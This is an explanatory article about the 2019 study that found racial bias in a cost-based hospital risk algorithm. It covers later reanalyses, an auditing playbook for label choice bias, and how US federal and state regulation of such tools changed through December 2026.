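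But there is a simpler explanation in their own figures. The hospital's scores were biased because it spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. In this sample, Black patients cost slightly more than White patients, $978 a month against $915, with almost the same number of conditions, so a score based on cost would be much less biased. The firm was also testing its own product, and it had no laboratory results to check for illness that doctors had missed.

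### Reanalysing synthetic patients

Most outside researchers who want to re-examine the study have to use the synthetic dataset that its authors released. Software generated the records so that relationships between variables such as race, cost and illness would resemble those in the hospital's data.

Synthetic records are useful for checking calculations and testing what a different model would have done at this hospital, but they can't confirm that the bias exists anywhere else. They also carry over any faults in the original records, so if the hospital failed to diagnose some patients' diabetes, the synthetic patients will lack those diagnoses too. A pattern in a small group of synthetic patients may come from the software that generated them. Unlike the manufacturer's test on new patients, a reanalysis that reproduces the gap in synthetic records is therefore not a replication.

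Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used these data to test whether a developer whose only available label is cost should follow the usual advice to give a model every available input. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs, including past spending, age, sex and race, and another from only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic conditions the following year. The smaller model selected more of these high-need patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

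They also proved when leaving out an input will help. Let Y be the outcome that matters (illness), Y′ the label (cost), X the inputs the model keeps and Z the one in question. If the model's prediction is linear in Z, dropping Z reduces the average squared error in predicting Y whenever these two quantities have opposite signs:

E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

Suppose that, among patients with the same recorded health, White patients will go on to cost more but be slightly less ill. A cost model that uses race will raise White patients' scores, which improves its predictions of cost but worsens its ranking of patients by illness. Leaving race out prevents this particular error. If cost differed from illness only by random noise, extra inputs would still improve the ranking by illness, as they usually do.

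The hospital example doesn't show which of the 22 dropped inputs caused the harm. One of them was race, which the commercial algorithm already excluded, so removing past spending from that algorithm might help less. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also recommend collecting a better label where possible, and one was available in this case.

A developer would ideally spot a bad label before training a model on it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) tested a method for this, called AEquity, on the hospital study's public data, which are synthetic records. The method trains a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimates how many records the network needs to do this well for each racial group. If a label picks out similar Black and White patients as high-risk, the two estimates should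 be about the same.

With a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black, the estimates for high-risk patients differed by 0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale when the label was total cost, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.16). Among low-risk patients, some difference remained with every label, though it was smallest for chronic conditions.

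The test used a problem whose answer was already known, and a sample this small could miss a modest bias in the health label. The method also can't show why two groups differ. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who finds a distorted label still needs a better one, which takes medical expertise, time and money to get.

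## How the study shaped audits and regulation, 2019 to 2026

### Letters from New York and the Senate

On 25 October 2019, the day after the study came out, two New York regulators wrote to David Wichmann, the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group. Linda Lacewell, who ran the state's Department of Financial Services, and Howard Zucker, the state health commissioner, told him to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. Government Technology printed much of the letter. According to Fierce Healthcare, the regulators called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not". They argued that state law forbids insurers to rely on, produce or promote a discriminatory algorithm. Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* describes the letter as the first step in an investigation.

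UnitedHealth was badly placed to meet the demand, because it had already repeated the researchers' analysis on national data and found the same gap. The regulators, however, described the problem imprecisely when they wrote that the algorithm relied on historic spending "to triage and diagnose current patients". The algorithm did not diagnose patients, and its main fault was that it predicted future spending.

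The phrase "whether intentional or not" fits this case better. The developers had left race out of the inputs, and the study measured a difference in results without examining motive. A law that punishes only deliberate discrimination would be hard to apply to such an algorithm. The federal government moved towards that narrower standard in 2026.

On 3 December 2019, Democratic senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, and to the agency that runs Medicare. They asked what both agencies were doing about biased algorithms in health care and whether their enforcement powers were adequate. They also wrote to the heads of UnitedHealth Group, Blue Cross Blue Shield, Cigna, Humana and Aetna, asking which algorithms the companies used and what safeguards they had. Wyden's office announced the letters in *Wyden, Booker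 Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*.

The two senators could not, on their own, force anyone to answer their letters. Earlier that year they had introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would have required companies to fix discriminatory algorithms, but Congress did not pass it. In 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate that many algorithms of this kind were still in use.

### A manual for auditors

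The researchers also turned their method into instructions for others in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), which draws on work with hospitals, insurers, technology companies and regulators. The playbook defines bias by the study's calibration test, extended from race to other sensitive traits.

The playbook has four steps: inventory, screen, retrain and prevent. An organisation begins by listing every algorithm it uses or is developing. Often nobody keeps such a list, and staff may not think of a score as an algorithm, so Obermeyer and colleagues include any quantitative information meant to inform a decision, even a point score that a doctor adds up. They suggest searching the record system for variable names containing words like "risk" or "index", and putting a senior executive in charge of the list.

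After screening the algorithms on the list, the organisation retrains the biased ones on a better label. If that isn't possible, it can collect new data or stop using the algorithm. To prevent bias from recurring, it gives staff a safe way to report concerns and keeps a record of what each algorithm predicts. It also repeats its audits, because an algorithm that passed once can fail later, for example when a hospital starts using it on children instead of adults.

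### Why an accuracy check is not enough

To show how screening works, Obermeyer and colleagues describe an auditor at an accountable care organisation whose staff use a "risk engine". The auditor asks which variable the engine predicts, and the team lead, a bit confused by the question, says that it predicts risk. Only the developer's promotional material names the variable, which is total medical spending over the next year. The playbook calls this variable the "actual target", another term for the label.

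The auditor then establishes that the score is used to help choose patients for extra care, so the ideal target is health needs "for which extra help and attention can make a difference". This wording comes closer than the study's own standard to describing how much patients would benefit from extra care, but the playbook still measures need mainly by counting active chronic conditions.

It would be tempting to skip all this and check whether the algorithm predicts accurately for each race. An invented example shows why that fails. Suppose a health system spends $4,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient and $3,200 on each condition of a Black patient. An algorithm predicts every patient's spending perfectly, and two patients both have a predicted cost of $16,000:

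White patient: $16,000 / $4,000 = 4 conditions

Black patient: $16,000 / $3,200 = 5 conditions

If an algorithm predicts costs without error for both Black and white patients, an auditor who compares predicted with actual costs will find nothing wrong. Checking that the training data included enough Black patients won't reveal the bias either. The commercial algorithm was less exact, but it would have passed a cost check for the same reason.

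Accuracy checks can catch faults other than a badly chosen label. A pulse oximeter, for example, estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from the light that the skin absorbs, and it performs worse for Black patients, probably because its developers tested it mostly on White ones. Comparing its readings with true blood oxygen exposes the error, since blood oxygen is what the doctor wants to know. But if an algorithm is trained to predict the wrong thing, checking how accurately it predicts that thing won't reveal the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that no automatic check can find this label choice bias, because a person has to say what the algorithm should be predicting.

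Once the ideal target is settled, the auditor repeats the study's comparison by plotting each group's average health need in each band of scores. If the graph is hard to read, the auditor can run a statistical test at the programme's cut-off. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise with several measures of health.

### Other tools with the same weakness

Obermeyer and colleagues say label choice bias is the most common kind they have met in their audits. Their screening table includes these tools:

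| Tool | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the difference may matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage index | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency, and the resources the patient is likely to use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
| "No-show" score for clinic bookings | Patients choosing not to come | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more barriers to getting there |
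| Prediction of new disease | The start of the disease | A diagnosis code on a bill | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |
| Arthritis grade from knee X-rays | Severity of the arthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss causes of pain in underserved groups |

They rate every tool in the table as having a high risk of bias. The rating is a hypothesis about where to look first, and the auditor still has to test it.

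Obermeyer and colleagues tested the triage index with a large academic medical centre. Nearly every American emergency department uses this index to decide who sees a medical team first. The hospital worried that expected use of resources was a poor guide to urgency. The researchers asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses which conditions they would least want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes that they could find in the hospital's records. The index caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients, though the researchers don't give figures for the gap.

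The triage audit used a different standard of fairness from the 2019 study. The study's calibration test suits a programme with few, expensive places, but a quick first assessment in an emergency department costs little by comparison, and a missed heart attack may be fatal. The audit's researchers therefore focused mainly on how often the index missed critical conditions in each group.

### Testing an algorithm from the outside

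To graph need against score, an auditor needs to know what scores the model gave and what happened to the patients, but doesn't need the model's code or inputs. This makes the method attractive to regulators, because vendors usually keep their models secret. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that regulators investigating a company start by demanding its inventory of algorithms, then compare each one's ideal and actual targets to decide which to test. Accreditation bodies could certify organisations that have done this work themselves.

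They compare this approach with employment law. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that used minimum height and weight as proxies for guards' strength. The requirements shut out many women, and the prisons could have tested strength directly. A hospital that ranks patients by cost when it has records of their illnesses is in a similar position, at least by analogy.

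The data for such an audit can be hard to get. An auditor needs the score, race and later health of every patient the algorithm ranked, including those it passed over. Many organisations don't record race. Auditors can estimate it from surnames and addresses, but these estimates are more reliable for groups than for individuals. The hospital may have the health outcomes while the vendor has only insurance claims.

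Algorithms can also overlook sick people who have never been tested. One of the researchers' partners wanted to find people with badly controlled diabetes and offer them diet and exercise programmes. Such tools are often built to treat anyone without a blood sugar result as healthy, although some of these people have never seen a doctor. The partner instead trained its algorithm only on people with a result and used it to predict blood sugar for everyone else. It planned to send home-testing kits to the untested people with the highest predictions. The early predictions disproportionately identified patients of colour and people in poorer areas, but the kits had not yet confirmed them.

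### From advice to binding rules

In April 2020, four months after the senators wrote to the FTC, Andrew Smith, the head of its consumer protection bureau, cited the study in advice to businesses called *Using Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms*. He used it as an example of a well-meant algorithm steering help to healthier White patients, and told companies that the FTC looks at an algorithm's results as well as its inputs. In a second post, in April 2021, the FTC warned that selling or using a racially biased algorithm could break the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Its health-care example was COVID-19 prediction models. Both posts explained how the FTC interpreted existing law and created no new duties.

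In August 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to the chief executives of 30 hospitals asking for a list of the commercial decision-making tools they used, and for details of how they used them and guarded against racial bias. The list amounted to the inventory described in the playbook. The letters set no standard for the tools.

Binding federal rules followed, but they cover many kinds of decision tools, so the study's influence on them is harder to judge. In December 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the first, which set transparency requirements for predictive tools in certified health-record software. HHS (2023) said this software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals. From January 2025 developers had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, often called a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes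 off?* (2026) lists some of them: the tool's intended use, the data it learned from, its known risks, and how its developer had validated it. Developers also had to manage their tools' risks.

A model card could have helped a careful buyer spot the problem with the algorithm in the 2019 study by showing that it was meant to find patients with complex needs but had been validated against costs. But the rule only required developers to disclose this information, so a tool with poor results could stay on sale. The rule also covered only tools that came with certified software, so it would probably not have applied to a claims-based score that a hospital bought separately.

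The second federal rule deals with discrimination directly. Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 HHS added § 92.210, which applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers paper flowcharts as well as software. Fierce Healthcare's *HHS restores nondiscrimination protections, expands provisions to telehealth, AI* includes risk prediction among the covered uses, so a score that helps choose patients for extra care seems to be covered.

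The duty falls mainly on the hospital. HHS wrote in the same 2024 rule that organisations "cannot outsource or contract away their civil rights obligations", so a hospital can't simply blame its vendor. It must obey the general ban and, since May 2025, must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

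Checking an algorithm's inputs for protected traits is a poor way to find label choice bias. This method suits a separate campaign to remove race from clinical formulas, such as one for estimating kidney function, but the algorithm in the 2019 study never used race. A hospital would still have had to identify that algorithm because its inputs included age and sex, but a model that predicts cost without using any protected traits could do the same harm without being identified. Obermeyer and colleagues had warned in the playbook against concentrating on inputs, and they argue that race can even be a useful input when an algorithm predicts the right thing.

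States have mostly regulated insurers. In 2021, Colorado passed a law against unfair discrimination through insurers' use of algorithms and outside data. New York's Department of Financial Services, which had written to UnitedHealth, sent health insurers a questionnaire in November 2022 asking how they measured differences in health outcomes between groups, according to HSF Kramer's *NY DFS Issues Industry Letter on Health Outcomes and Disparities* (2022). In July 2024, the department told insurers not to use AI or outside consumer data without first assessing them for unfair discrimination. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* reports that an insurer that finds a disproportionate effect on one group must look for a less biased alternative, and that insurers are responsible for the tools they buy from others.

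That is close to what the playbook recommends, but *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2024) describes guidance on underwriting (deciding whom to insure) and pricing, not on how hospitals choose patients for a care programme.

### What was in force in December 2026

By early December 2026 the federal government had ended one of the relevant protections and scheduled the end of another:

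| Federal rule | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards (2023) | Predictive tools in certified record software | In force until at least 27 December 2026, then ends |
| Section 1557, § 92.210 (2024) | Decision tools used by federally funded health programmes | In force |
| Title VI rules on discriminatory effects | Race, colour and national origin in all HHS-funded programmes | Ended in July 2026 |

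The model card requirements are being removed as part of a wider cut to the requirements for health record software. In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and to "fully remove" the model card requirements (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The final rule of 26 October 2026 removed only 14 criteria, and Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes it as significantly scaled back. But ONC still abolished the model card requirements and also dropped the duty to manage the tools' risks. It gives reducing the burden on developers as a main reason. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports expected savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule.

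Most of the final rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). After that, hospitals that want the same information from vendors will have to negotiate for it.

The change to HHS's regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bears directly on the 2019 case. Title VI bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, and the regulations had long extended the ban to practices with a discriminatory effect (disparate impact). On 23 July 2026 HHS abolished that extension with immediate effect. It said that Congress had banned only intentional discrimination and that the old rules encouraged hospitals and others to make decisions by race to look compliant. Investigators may still use statistical gaps, along with other evidence, to show intent.

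Patients had never been able to make much use of the old rules in court. In 2001 the Supreme Court decided that individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies. The agencies are now withdrawing from that role, and LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) concludes that people with such claims effectively have no recourse under that law.

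HHS's concern about decisions based on race doesn't apply to the fix that Obermeyer and his colleagues proposed, because their models never used race. A hospital needs data on race to discover the bias, but not to choose patients afterwards.

Section 1557 is still in effect. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, which did not include § 92.210. HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) in June that the other provisions "remain in force". LeadingAge notes that the July change is limited to Title VI.

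It is less clear how § 92.210 now applies to an algorithm that disadvantages Black patients without anyone intending it. Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that the ban is no broader than Title VI as HHS now reads it. But § 92.210 also requires hospitals to reduce the risk of discrimination from the tools they identify, which would be an odd requirement if the ban covered only deliberate discrimination.
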